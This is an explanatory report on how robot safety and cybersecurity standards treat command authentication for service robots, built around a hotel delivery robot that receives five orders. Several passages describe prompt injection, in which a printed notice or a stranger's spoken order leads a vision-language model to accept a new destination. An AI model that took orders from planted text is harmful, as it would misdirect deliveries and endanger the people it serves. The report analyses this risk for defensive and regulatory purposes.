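# Certification standards for command authentication in consumer and service robots

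## What command authentication is and how a robot comes to be certified

Command authentication is the set of checks a robot makes before it acts on a command, covering where the command comes from and whether that source has permission to give it. These checks matter most for service robots, which do useful tasks for people outside industrial production, at home or in places such as hotels and hospitals. In an April 2026 working draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), industrial robots belong in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, while service robots may have users of any age or ability, any of whom can also talk to the robot.

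A command is any input that starts, changes or stops what a robot does, such as a tap in an app, a spoken sentence or a message from another computer. The command source is the person, device, program or object that the command comes from. Authentication means checking that a command source is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation means deciding whether an authenticated source may give this particular command. A night cleaner with a genuine staff account passes authentication, but the hotel may not authorise cleaners to open the robot's parcel compartment. A manager may have every permission, but the robot cannot reliably authenticate a manager who shouts an order through a closed door.

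Older robots authenticated commands largely by the channel they arrived on. A button on the housing, a remote control and a maintenance cable each carried only commands, so a designer could protect each one separately with a lock or a password. Conversation in the lobby never affected the motors because the machine had no way to turn speech into movement.

Robots that take orders in ordinary language lose that separation unless designers restore it. Such a robot may run on a vision-language model, an AI model that can plan a robot's actions from images and text together. Software turns speech into text, the camera picks up any writing in view, and the app's message is already text, so all three reach the same model as words. Two guests chatting about a parcel ("that should really go to 110") produce much the same input as a receptionist giving an instruction, and so does a written note on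 the wall. Designers can attach a provenance label to each piece of data, which records the channel through which it entered the robot. Without these labels, the model can use only wording and context to distinguish orders from other text. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that an AI model reads so that it treats them as orders.

### One hotel robot and five orders

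Consider a wheeled hotel robot with a locked compartment, whose job is to take a parcel to Room 101. It receives five orders.

Suppose a receptionist sends a robot a delivery job through the hotel's app. Before setting off, the robot should check that the message comes from a genuine staff account and that the account is allowed to send deliveries. Even in this simple case, someone else may be using the receptionist's phone, because a login identifies only the account. Most hotels could accept this risk for an ordinary parcel, but for a guest's medicine they might want the receptionist to enter a code as well.

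Suppose a stranger uses the internet to tell a robot to drive to the loading bay and unlock its compartment. The robot should refuse, however official the wording, and alert the staff. But if the stranger has stolen the receptionist's password, authentication succeeds and only authorisation can block the order. A rule that the compartment opens only at the delivery address would still protect the parcel.

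A visitor in the corridor says, "Bring that to the bar instead." This case is harder, because the hotel wants its robot to respond to visitors. The robot can reasonably answer, move aside or give directions to the lift, but it should keep its destination or ask the reception desk about the change and wait for a reply. The visitor may be the guest from Room 101 and have a fair claim to the parcel, but the robot can't confirm that from a voice it has never heard. The guest needs some other evidence, such as a code on the phone registered with the hotel.

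Next the camera picks up a printed notice saying that Room 101 has moved and deliveries now go to Room 110. Anyone with a printer could have put it up, so the robot should treat it as an unconfirmed claim about the building and ask the staff. It should still pay attention to some writing, such as a wet-floor sign, whoever put it there. A workable rule is that the robot may slow down or take more care because of text from an unknown source, but may not accept a new destination or task from it.

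Finally, a passer-by shouts "stop". The robot should stop at once without checking who is speaking, because somebody may get hurt if it ignores a justified shout, whereas obeying a needless one only makes the parcel late. The passer-by gains no other control over the robot, and setting off again is a separate command with its own checks. Since anyone can stop the robot, one person could hold up deliveries all evening, and a robot that stops in front of a fire exit creates a hazard. Staff therefore need a way to notice repeated stops and move the robot.

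EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, which describes a passer-by in the robot's path. It defines an "operator" as a person who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The receptionist fits that definition. On a plain reading, so does the visitor once the robot acts on the visitor's words, because the definition depends on what a person does and does not mention permission.

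### Who writes the standards

Committees of specialists write standards, which set out technical requirements and how to test for them. ISO publishes international standards in most fields, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic equipment. Europe's standards bodies are CEN for general subjects, CENELEC for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. UL, an American organisation that began as Underwriters Laboratories, writes safety standards used mainly in North America.

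Standards bodies often publish the same text under different names. ISO (2024) put a draft of ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots, to a vote between August and November 2024. CEN processed the draft in parallel, and Slovenia's standards institute issued the identical text under its own number. The final draft is now in ISO's approval phase and will replace the 2014 edition.

The British government's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (Department for Business and Trade, 2026) describes three types of machinery standard. Type-A standards set out basic concepts and design principles for all machinery, as ISO 12100 does for risk assessment. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, or one type of safeguard, across many kinds of machine. ANSI, the American standards institute, gives ISO 13850 on emergency stops as an example. Type-C standards give detailed specifications for one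 category of machine, as ISO 10218-1 does for industrial robots.

When a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard prevails. ISO working draft 25874, dated April 2026, is a planned type-B standard for requirements that service and industrial robots share. A command authentication rule placed there would apply to both kinds of robot, but a type-C standard could still override it.

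### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

A maker's obligation to follow a standard comes from law, not from its publication by ISO or CEN. EU product laws set essential requirements, which are goals that a product must meet before it is sold, and mostly leave the technical detail to standards. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, describes machinery law this way. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces this approach to the New Legislative Framework, a set of model provisions for product laws that the EU adopted in 2008.

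A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives a recognised way to meet essential requirements. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a standard, the body writes one or adopts an international text, and the Commission assesses the result and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Products built to the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means they are legally assumed to meet the requirements it covers. A UL standard cannot confer this presumption, because only a European standard can become a harmonised one. Makers may choose another technical solution, as the Commission states in its guidance on harmonised standards. They must then show for themselves that the solution meets the law, which will be reason enough for many to prefer the standard.

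The industrial robot standards show how long the last step can take. According to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the compliance software vendor IBF Solutions, ISO published the revised ISO 10218 in February 2025. CEN's version followed, and the Commission cited it on 7 September 2026, about nineteen months after the ISO publication. A court ruling on free public access to harmonised standards had raised a copyright problem that put the citation in doubt. The citation falls under the old Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. It therefore gives makers a presumption of conformity for about four and a half months, unless the Commission cites the standard again under the new regulation.

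IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported in October 2026 that the European Commission expected to carry over the vast majority of the more than 800 standards on the old list, with a first new list due before the end of the year. Some will not give a full presumption of conformity, because committees wrote them before the new requirements existed. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asked CEN and CENELEC for further work, including standards for autonomous mobile machinery and for safety functions that depend on outside connections, software or data. The two bodies missed the first deadline, 20 January 2026, for some of this work.

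A product that follows a listed standard is not always presumed to meet every legal requirement. British machinery rules still follow the older EU pattern, and in August 2026 the Department for Business and Trade listed a standard for high-pressure water jet machines but excluded four requirements from the presumption of conformity, partly because the standard did not deal adequately with the reliability of the controls that start the water. A maker who follows that standard fully must still prove separately that those controls are safe. An unrestricted listing does not guarantee full coverage either. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warns that a standard in the Official Journal may still fail to cover every necessary aspect. A robot could therefore comply fully with a listed standard without the presumption covering who may give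 it orders.

Filling such a gap through the usual standards process is slow. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission estimates that a standard takes six years on average to develop, and that reforms it proposed in October 2026 would cut this to four. A standard published today after the average development time would have been started in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

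As a fallback, the Commission can write technical rules itself, called "common specifications", which confer the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Machinery Regulation allows this only when a request to the European standards bodies has failed and no suitable standard is expected. Ashton describes a political deal of 9 June 2026 that would let the Commission act without a prior request, but only as a last resort and under a power that expires after 48 months. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the Machinery Regulation among the laws the change would amend. Industry groups dislike the idea and want the existing committees to remain in charge of standards.

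### Who checks the finished robot

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets EU machinery law. The maker carries it out either alone or with an outside body. For most machines the maker does it alone, so a robot that people call certified has often not been tested by a laboratory.

The Machinery Regulation sorts machines using a list in its Annex I. If a machine is not on the list, the maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file and declares conformity alone. Part B has nineteen categories, including circular saws and presses. Makers of Part B machines may declare conformity alone only if they have followed harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the category and cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the task. The six categories in Part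 A always require a notified body. It may examine the design and a sample machine, approve the maker's quality system, or inspect each machine individually.

Service robots are not on the list, so the maker of the hotel robot would normally declare conformity without a notified body. Part A does, however, include machinery with built-in systems that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. If the robot relies on such a system to detect people and brake, a notified body must examine that system, but not the rest of the robot. A vision-language model that decides which room to visit probably falls outside Part A, because the Regulation ties safety functions to protective measures against risk, and choosing a delivery address is hardly a protective measure. The part of the robot that decides whose orders to follow could then reach the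 market with no outside examination under this law.

The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover. It may therefore not apply to a small robot vacuum cleaner for the home, although it does apply to a cleaning robot for a hotel lobby.

When the assessment is complete, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product's compliance. The maker also puts the CE marking on the machine before selling it. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears after the marking. A hotel manager who finds no number there can infer that the maker did the assessment itself, at least for machinery law.

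National authorities can ask for the technical file afterwards, and the maker must keep it for at least ten years. The authorities check few products, however. According to Ashton, they checked 102 per million EU inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and the Commission calls this surveillance "insufficient" in its annual report on the single market.

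## What the robot safety standards say about who may give commands

A maker looking for rules on who may command the hotel robot would probably start with ISO 13482. Anyone can read the scope, some of the definitions and the contents pages of both the 2014 edition and the draft second edition. ISO sells the rest, so only the titles of the clauses on control are public. The titles and page numbers show which subjects the standard covers and roughly how much space each gets, but not whether a clause contains requirements (marked "shall") or only recommendations (marked "should").

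### The 2014 edition

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) applies to "personal care robots", in particular mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. The hotel robot fits best in the mobile servant category. Strict command authentication would be awkward for some of the intended users, who may include care-home residents unable to remember a password.

Most of the clauses deal with physical hazards such as batteries, sharp shapes, noise and collisions. The clauses on how people control the robot are mainly 6.9 on the user interface, 6.10 on operating modes and 6.11 on manual control devices. Clause 6.9 is about a page long, starting on page 48. No title in the contents mentions cybersecurity, identity or permission. The edition lists other standards that a maker needs in order to apply it, including one on preventing unexpected start-up and one on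 emergency stops, but none on cybersecurity.

The contents pages of the 2014 edition show that the committee gave unauthorised use no clause of its own. They stop at the second level of numbering, however, so 6.9 or 6.11 may still contain a short rule against it.

The title of clause 5.12, "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", doesn't establish whether the clause covers command sources. A robot that hands a parcel to the wrong person has arguably made an incorrect decision, but the title applies equally well to a robot that mistakes a glass door for an open doorway.

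Risk assessment is a more promising route. The edition covers robots used as intended or under conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee. A maker that sells a talking robot to a hotel can foresee that guests will talk to it. If a guest's order could lead to an injury, the maker has good reason to assess that order as a hazard, even if no clause mentions it. The weakness is that the maker decides how much protection is enough. One maker might require a code for certain orders, while another might judge that low speed and soft edges already make any order safe.

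### What the second edition adds

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft second edition of the standard, has a wider scope than the first and covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional service. Its foreword lists the main changes, including new clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that work with lifts. The committee also removed the clauses on robots that carry people. The contents pages of the two editions compare as follows on command sources.

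| Subject | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | 6.9, a page or a little more | 6.12, about three pages in seven parts |
| Several command devices for one robot | No visible title | 6.12.5 |
| Cableless or detachable command devices | No visible title | 6.12.6 |
| Protection against unauthorised use | No visible title | 6.12.7 |
| Manual control devices | 6.11 | 6.13, with a part on unintended operation |
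| Operating modes | 6.10 | 6.14, with parts on autonomous, semi-autonomous, manual and maintenance modes |
| Cybersecurity and data privacy | No clause | 6.15, with a part on access privileges |

Clause 6.12.7, "Protection against unauthorized use", comes closest to command authentication. It may not be new, since the foreword does not mention it among the main changes. The draft's table of contents lists one more level of headings than the 2014 edition's, so the rule could have been in the older edition without being listed there. Clause 6.15 is definitely new. The title of its third part, "Measures for cyber security managing access privilege and stability of operation", mentions access privilege, which is close to authorisation.

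Both provisions are short. Clause 6.12.7, on unauthorised use, begins on page 61 of the draft along with five other headings, including all those on manual control devices, so it can fill only part of that page. The provision on access privileges shares page 65 with the one on data privacy and the start of clause 7. A single sentence with "shall" could still oblige a maker to authenticate every command source, but a few lines leave little room for the detail a test laboratory would want, such as which commands need a check, how often the check may fail and how to measure the failure rate.

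The draft's table of contents gives no sign of that detail elsewhere. Many of the clauses on physical hazards end with a section on verification and validation, which covers how to show that the protection works. The clauses on the user interface and cybersecurity have no such section, and the general clause on verification and validation for the entire standard is about a page long. Two annexes give example methods for evaluating how a robot boards a lift and how far it travels while braking, but no annex title mentions unauthorised use.

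A committee can also add detail by making another standard compulsory. The draft does this for dozens of standards, on subjects from noise measurement to battery chargers, but none is a dedicated cybersecurity standard such as IEC 62443 or EN 18031. Unless the final text adds one, the requirements of clause 6.15 must be written out in the clause itself, and laboratories may use security tests from elsewhere but don't have to.

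The definitions also have no entries for "authentication", "authorisation" or "command". They are in alphabetical order, so the first two would fall between "allowed contact" and "autonomous mode", and the third just before "command device". The draft also adopts the vocabulary of two other standards, one on risk assessment and one on robotics in general. Any entry for "unauthorized use" would come later in the alphabet, in the part of the draft that ISO sells.

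### Which edition counts today

The final draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, entered ISO's approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to a catalogue entry. ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The robotics committee's list that month had the 2014 edition at stage 90.92, ISO's code for a standard due for revision.

A final draft must pass one more vote, with approval from at least 75 per cent of the national members that vote. ISO's monthly bulletin lists votes and new standards, and ISO 13482 is in neither list in the issue covering July 2026 (ISO, 2026). The only robotics standard ISO published that month contains test methods for how legged robots move.

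As of 1 August 2026, ISO's own records show the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as the valid one. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, by the testing company Intertek, nevertheless advertises a webinar on "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard", but a webinar notice is weaker evidence than ISO's records. The label may come from a missed publication date. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gives a publication date of 22 March 2026 next to the status "Not Published".

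A hotel manager who reads "certified to ISO 13482" in a brochure needs to know which edition the maker used. The 2014 edition has no cybersecurity clause, and a claim about the 2026 edition may rest on a draft that ISO can still change or reject. Even if ISO publishes it, the 2026 edition would not cover robots already in service, because each edition excludes robots made before its publication date.

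The 2014 edition has an annex linking it to the old EU Machinery Directive, while the 2024 draft has one annex for the Directive and another for the EU Machinery Regulation. Only the titles of the draft's annexes are public, so it is unclear whether the committee offers clause 6.12.7 or clause 6.15 as a way to meet a specific legal requirement. If it does not, a maker could follow both clauses and gain no presumption of conformity from them.

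### Robots and harms outside the standard

ISO 13482 does not cover many robots that take orders from the public. Both editions exclude toys, medical devices, industrial robots, robots that fly or travel on water, robots for military or "public force" use, and any robot faster than 20 km/h. The 2024 draft also excludes driverless industrial trucks, certain self-driving cargo carriers, and cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own IEC standards. It sets no requirements for robots in road traffic.

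The exclusions for cleaning and mowing robots matter most at home, since those are the robots a household is most likely to own. The exclusion for toys also matters, because a toy robot may hold long conversations with a child. In a care home, the standard would cover a robot that brings tea but not one that counts as a medical device. Two robots could therefore run the same speech software and receive the same command, yet fall under different standards.

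The draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them falls within its scope. A vacuum cleaner with an arm that also fetches objects would probably be covered. For harder cases, the draft refers makers to ISO/TR 23482-2, a technical report with guidance on which applications the standard covers and where there are overlaps or gaps between it and the standards for similar products. This guidance can help a maker find the right standard, but it cannot supply a rule on command sources if that standard has none.

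The standards also cover only some kinds of harm. ISO limits the draft "primarily to human safety". The 2014 edition concentrated on hazards related to human care but also covered domestic animals and property where appropriate. If the hotel robot follows the printed notice and takes the parcel to Room 110, braking for every pedestrian on the way, the guest in Room 101 loses a parcel but nobody gets hurt. A standard primarily about human safety gives a laboratory little reason to fail the robot for that.

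If the compartment instead holds a guest's medicine and the robot opens it because a child asks, the authentication failure is much the same, but someone could be poisoned, so the maker would have a strong reason to treat the command as a safety hazard. Whether the standard covers a wrong command may therefore depend on what the robot is carrying, which a maker can't fully know in advance. The word "primarily" leaves some room for harms other than physical injury, such as a leaked camera recording, which falls under the draft's clause on data privacy.

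Researchers have concentrated on physical harm as well. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. It also found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. The review covers only humanoid robots, and the number of papers on a risk doesn't show how dangerous it is. Still, a committee writing a detailed rule on command sources would find less research to build on than one writing about collisions.

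### Machines that answer to one controller

Other branches of machine safety have dealt with command sources for longer, usually by tying a machine to a particular control. Industrial robots are the clearest case. Part 1 of their standard, ISO 10218, covers the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the applications and enclosed work areas, called cells, that companies build around it.

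Industrial robotics has an established principle called single point of control. To teach a robot a new movement, a technician may have to stand within its reach, holding a portable control panel called a teach pendant. While the technician has control through the pendant, nobody should be able to start the robot from anywhere else. Otherwise, a colleague at the main cabinet who hasn't seen the technician could press "start" and set the arm moving. Emergency stops elsewhere in the cell should still work, however.

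The principle determines which control has priority without establishing who is using it, so anyone who picks up the pendant can move the robot just as the technician could. Factories can tolerate this because they keep the public out and train the people they let in, but a hotel corridor is open to untrained people.

A hotel robot also has more legitimate command sources than a robot in a cell. Within a minute, the receptionist may send it a job from an app, the lift may exchange signals with it and a guest may ask it to move aside. It couldn't do its job if it were limited to one source all day. The factory rule of one source would work well during maintenance, because a mechanic with a hand near the wheels needs to know that no delivery job can start them. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has separate clauses on maintenance mode and on multiple command devices, but the titles alone don't show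 whether the committee adopted this principle.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 also added cybersecurity to the industrial standard, to the extent that an attack could affect safety. The single point of control depends on cybersecurity because giving the pendant priority doesn't protect anyone if someone on the network can imitate it.

IEC 62745 deals with cableless control systems for machinery, such as a hand-held remote for a crane. When two cranes of the same model work in one yard, each must respond only to its own remote. Makers commonly solve this by pairing each remote with a receiver that acts only on messages carrying that remote's identifying code. Pairing prevents accidental mix-ups, but an attacker may be able to record and copy a simple code. Protection against deliberate misuse therefore requires messages that an outsider cannot forge or replay.

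Robotic mowers often also require a PIN before they will start. This comes closer to authenticating a person, because the owner knows the PIN and a passing child presumably does not. It also makes a stolen mower less useful. A PIN is more practical for a mower than for the hotel robot, because the mower's owner gives few commands and can enter it at the start of the season or after a stop, whereas hotel staff would soon tire of entering a code for every delivery.

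These examples show how makers connect a machine to its controller, but they are weaker evidence of what certification requires. It is unconfirmed whether IEC 62745 requires pairing in every case, or whether IEC 60335-2-107, the standard for robotic mowers, requires a PIN rather than allowing it as one of several options.

The same uncertainty applies to UL 3300, which Intertek presents as a North American requirement for service robots. The summary of Intertek's webinar on UL 3300 and ISO 13482 lists navigation, collision avoidance, human factors and the effects of software and AI on safety, but not command sources. The summary is a short advertisement, so it is weak evidence of what either standard contains, but it does suggest what Intertek expects robot makers to ask about.

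### Five orders and a standard written for devices

Pairing, PINs and the single point of control are all designed for commands that come from a device, and so is the 2024 draft of ISO 13482. ISO defines a command device as a "device that enables the operator or a user to control the robot". A manual control device is one that a person operates and that connects into the robot's control circuit. According to a note in the draft, one or more of these on a panel or housing form a command device. This describes a box of buttons well, and the five orders to the hotel robot show how far it applies beyond that.

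When the receptionist gives an order through the app, the phone is a cableless command device on a plain reading, because it enables a user to control the robot. Several clause titles are relevant, including those on multiple command devices, unauthorised use and access privileges. A rule about devices can still fail to verify who is holding the phone, as can a login.

The stranger on the internet also uses a device that the hotel never approved. A rule against commands from such devices would naturally belong in clauses 6.12.7 and 6.15, and protection against unauthorised use would presumably have to stop a stranger from unlocking the compartment. The stolen password is harder to address. A rule on access privileges could limit the damage if it required makers to restrict what each account may do. The title of 6.15.3 is consistent with such a rule but does not establish that the draft contains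 one.

The draft treats stopping and starting separately. Clause 6.2 covers stopping functions, and clause 6.3 covers interlocks, which block a start or restart until certain conditions hold. This structure suits a robot that anyone, including a passer-by, may stop but only some people may restart. Another clause covers moving the robot in an emergency, which could matter when someone has stopped it in front of a fire exit. The clause titles don't show whether a shouted "stop" counts as a stopping function. Speech recognition may miss the word in a noisy lobby, where a red button would still work, so a maker would be unwise to rely on a voice command as the only way to stop the robot.

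The definition is hard to apply to the visitor who says "Bring that to the bar instead", because the visitor holds no device. The nearest thing to one is the robot's microphone, which lets people control the robot when it acts on speech. If the microphone counts as a command device, it is a properly installed one that everybody within earshot shares. Pairing it with the robot achieves nothing, because the maker built it in and the manager and the visitor both speak through it. If the microphone does not count, the clauses on command devices do not cover spoken orders. In either case, the robot needs a check on the speaker or on the order itself.

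The draft's separate definitions of "operator" and "user" could narrow this gap, but both are in the part that ISO sells. If "user" means someone whom the hotel has authorised, the visitor is not a user and the robot should not accept the new destination. If it means anyone who interacts with the robot, a visitor who speaks to it is a user. The draft defines autonomous mode as one in which a robot carries out its assigned mission without direct human intervention, and gives the example of a service robot waiting for "an interaction (a command)". The committee plainly had in mind robots that wait for people to approach them, but the definition does not specify who may assign the mission.

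The printed notice fits worst, because whoever put it up may have left hours ago and nobody is operating anything when the robot reads it. The camera is a sensor, so the relevant titles are those on environmental sensing and on localisation and navigation. The public headings under environmental sensing concern objects and the surface the robot travels on. A laboratory could use them to check that the robot sees a suitcase in its path or a step in the floor. The problem with the notice arises after the camera has worked correctly, when the vision-language model treats the words as a new delivery address. A robot could therefore pass every test of its sensors and approved command devices and still take the parcel to Room 110.

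## What the cybersecurity standards require and how they are tested

Cybersecurity standards come closer to covering command authentication than ISO 13482 does, because they deal directly with who may access a product's data, settings and functions. Some also set out test procedures. Committees wrote them mainly for factory controllers and connected household products. Their weakness for the hotel robot is that they protect passwords, networks and personal data more closely than the machine's physical actions.

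### People, software and permissions in IEC 62443-4-2

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial automation. Part 4-2 (IEC, 2019) covers single components, such as a controller or a network switch, and groups its requirements under seven headings, beginning with identification and authentication. Makers of service robots can choose to follow it, although such robots are not its main subject.

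The IEC standard covers human users in requirement CR 1.1 and software processes and devices in CR 1.2. If the hotel robot followed both, the receptionist would log in under CR 1.1, and the robot and the lift's computer would identify themselves to each other under CR 1.2. CR 2.1 covers authorisation and requires a component to enforce what each authenticated user may do.

Four security levels describe how strong an attacker the component should withstand. At level 1, according to *Meaning of the security level*, a page from the drive maker SEW-Eurodrive's manual, the component must identify and authenticate all users (people, software and devices) well enough to protect against "casual or accidental access". Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means and ordinary skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated methods and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers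 those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation.

Higher levels add requirements. One enhancement to CR 1.1 calls for multifactor authentication of human users on all interfaces, according to the security requirements of the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that maintains Linux software for industrial products. This would be difficult for a hotel if every delivery required both a password and a staff card.

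The levels in Part 4-2 describe only a component's capabilities. The security that the whole system achieves is outside the standard's scope, so a robot could support level 2 and still be poorly protected in a hotel where all the staff share one account.

CIP's assessment of its own software is an example of how developers check CR 1.1. It lists two test cases and records that users can log in through interfaces such as a serial console or a web connection. CIP interprets the requirement as applying to each interface of a finished product. A tester who agreed would also have to check a robot's microphone, since people can gain access through it, and a robot that obeyed anyone's spoken commands would probably fail. Laboratories don't have to follow CIP's interpretation, however.

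CENELEC's draft amendment to the European version, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would revise CR 1.1 and CR 1.2 and add a subclause on security evaluation. It would also delete a subclause on least privilege, the principle that users get only the permissions they need. The headings do not show whether that principle moves to another clause.

### What EN 18031 protects

The most important text for a robot sold in the EU with Wi-Fi or another radio link is CEN-CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), better known as EN 18031. It supports the cybersecurity requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU's law on products that use radio. Part 1 covers equipment that connects to the internet and is meant to prevent harm to networks. Part 2 covers equipment that processes personal data, including toys, childcare products and wearables. Part 3 covers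 internet-connected equipment that handles money, which would include a hotel robot that sells drinks. All three parts have clauses on access control and authentication.

EN 18031 applies authentication to an "entity", which it defines as a user, a device, a service or the equipment itself. This definition suits the hotel robot because it covers both the receptionist and the lift.

Access control applies only to "assets", and Part 1 recognises two kinds. A security asset is a security function or the data it uses, such as a password or a list of access rights. A network asset is a function that uses the network, or the settings of that function. Part 2 replaces network assets with privacy assets, which are personal information and the functions that process it.

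Part 1 does not count a robot's wheels or parcel compartment as assets. CEN-CENELEC gives the example of a coffee machine, whose dispense button falls outside the access control requirement. Opening a parcel compartment seems similar. This exclusion is reasonable in a standard meant to protect networks, since misdelivering a parcel does not harm the network, but it means a robot could let any visitor redirect a parcel and still pass.

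### The access-control and authentication requirements

EN 18031 labels its access-control requirements ACM and its authentication requirements AUM. The table lists the main ones from Part 1, with the practical test for each.

| Requirement | What the maker must provide | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| ACM-1 | Access control for each security and network asset, unless an exception applies | Tries to reach each asset and confirms that the control exists |
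| ACM-2 | Access for authorised entities only | Where access depends on roles, confirms that each role has minimal permissions and only authorised users can change roles |
| AUM-1 | Authentication for sensitive access through network and user interfaces | Tries the access and checks that the robot authenticates |
| AUM-2 | At least one factor, meaning something a user knows, has or is | Logs in and compares the result with the maker's description |
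| AUM-3 | A proper check of the password, key or other proof | Tries a wrong password, part of the right one and another user's |
| AUM-4 | A way to change the password or other proof | Changes it and confirms that the old one no longer works |
| AUM-5 | Safe default passwords, and rules for setting new ones | Installs the product and uses the default password |

A further requirement, AUM-6, deals with brute force, in which an attacker guesses again and again.

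Under ACM-1, a maker can leave out access control if the product is meant for public access, if the place of use already keeps unauthorised people away, or if the law does not allow access control. AUM-1's exceptions are stricter for a screen or keypad than for a network connection. Over a network, a maker may omit authentication for certain functions and settings where the product's purpose requires access without it. At a user interface, this exception covers only reading information, so a robot whose touchscreen changes network settings needs a login unless the surroundings keep unauthorised people away from the screen.

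Part 2 sometimes requires two authentication factors, such as a password and a one-time code. This applies when a product exists specifically to process sensitive categories of information, such as health data, and someone reads that information through a user interface over a network. A care-home robot built to monitor residents' health would probably need two factors, but a delivery robot that occasionally carries medicine probably would not, because it can do its job without processing health data.

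The tests suit passwords better than voice or face recognition. AUM-2 accepts biometric checks, and CEN-CENELEC mentions fingerprints and face recognition as examples. Under AUM-3, a tester tries incorrect authenticators, but the requirement sets neither a false acceptance rate nor a minimum number of attempts. Suppose a voice check wrongly accepts one stranger in twenty. If a tester tries three strangers and their results are independent, the check has a 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, chance of rejecting all three. The robot would therefore usually pass, even though its check would wrongly accept strangers every day in a busy lobby.

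AUM-3 also includes a replay test, in which the tester records a successful login and sends it again. The test applies to messages sent over a network interface without confidentiality protection. The equivalent for speech would be to play a recording of the manager's voice into the robot's microphone. The replay test doesn't include this, but a careful tester could still try the recording as an incorrect authenticator.

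### Checking the documents and testing the product

An assessment under EN 18031 begins with a list of the product's assets. The *Asset Identification Guide* from the testing company Element explains that most of the standard's decision trees start with the words "For each", so the maker has to identify the assets before anyone can answer the questions. An asset missing from the list is not assessed until someone notices the omission.

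A decision tree turns a requirement into a short series of yes-or-no questions. For ACM-1, the assessor checks each asset against the three exceptions. If one applies, the path ends in "not applicable". Otherwise, it ends in "pass" if the product has an access control mechanism and "fail" if it doesn't. The maker must justify the path for every asset, and a single failed path or incorrect justification fails this part of the assessment.

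Nemko, another testing company, describes the exception for the place of use as one of the most misunderstood and says that some exceptions are deliberately hard to justify. These exceptions matter because an asset exempted from ACM-1 is also exempt from the later access control requirements and from AUM-1, which applies only where access control is required.

EN 18031 then separates three kinds of check:

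- The conceptual assessment examines the maker's documents and reasoning. An assessor can do it at a desk without seeing the robot.
- The functional completeness assessment compares the documents with the product. The assessor might scan the robot for network connections that the maker forgot to list.
- The functional sufficiency assessment tests whether the protection works, for instance by trying a wrong password.

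Not every requirement gets all three. GEC-5, the rule against unnecessary physical interfaces, has no sufficiency test, so under that rule the assessor looks for undocumented sockets and sensors but does not attack them.

Even the practical tests rely on the maker's documents. Under AUM-2, the tester logs in, checks that the mechanism works as described, and passes it if there is "no evidence" of a deviation. The conceptual assessment covers whether the mechanism was a good choice. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor is willing to question the maker's reasoning.

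CEN-CENELEC acknowledges in an annex that security has "no equivalents to a thermometer or frequency meter", that two evaluators may reach different opinions, and that most of the assessments rely on the maker supplying enough information. The drafting also has errors. In Part 2, the completeness check for microphones and other sensors gives a "fail" if the maker has left one undocumented and also a "fail" if every one is documented. The second "fail" is presumably a misprint, since a laboratory that followed the check literally would fail every robot with a microphone.

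A certificate for the industrial standard IEC 62443-4-2 does not replace an assessment against EN 18031. An annex to EN 18031 matches its requirements to those of the industrial standard, but states that meeting the industrial standard does not in itself mean conforming to EN 18031.

### What the EU's citation leaves out

The EU cited all three parts in the Official Journal with restrictions. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138*, dated 28 January 2025, sets out the restrictions and the reasons for them.

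The most important restriction concerns passwords. A note in AUM-5 allows the user to choose not to use any password. The Commission decided that this would leave authentication risks not properly addressed, so a product that lets its user go without a password gets no presumption of conformity from EN 18031. This applies to a hotel robot with a "skip" button on its password screen, even if the maker has followed every clause.

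Toys and childcare equipment within the relevant clauses of Part 2 have a presumption of conformity only if they ensure control by a parent or guardian. This restriction could matter for a talking toy robot, which ISO 13482 excludes. For equipment that handles money, the criteria in Part 3 for assessing secure updates give no presumption of conformity, because the Commission found none of the listed methods sufficient on its own.

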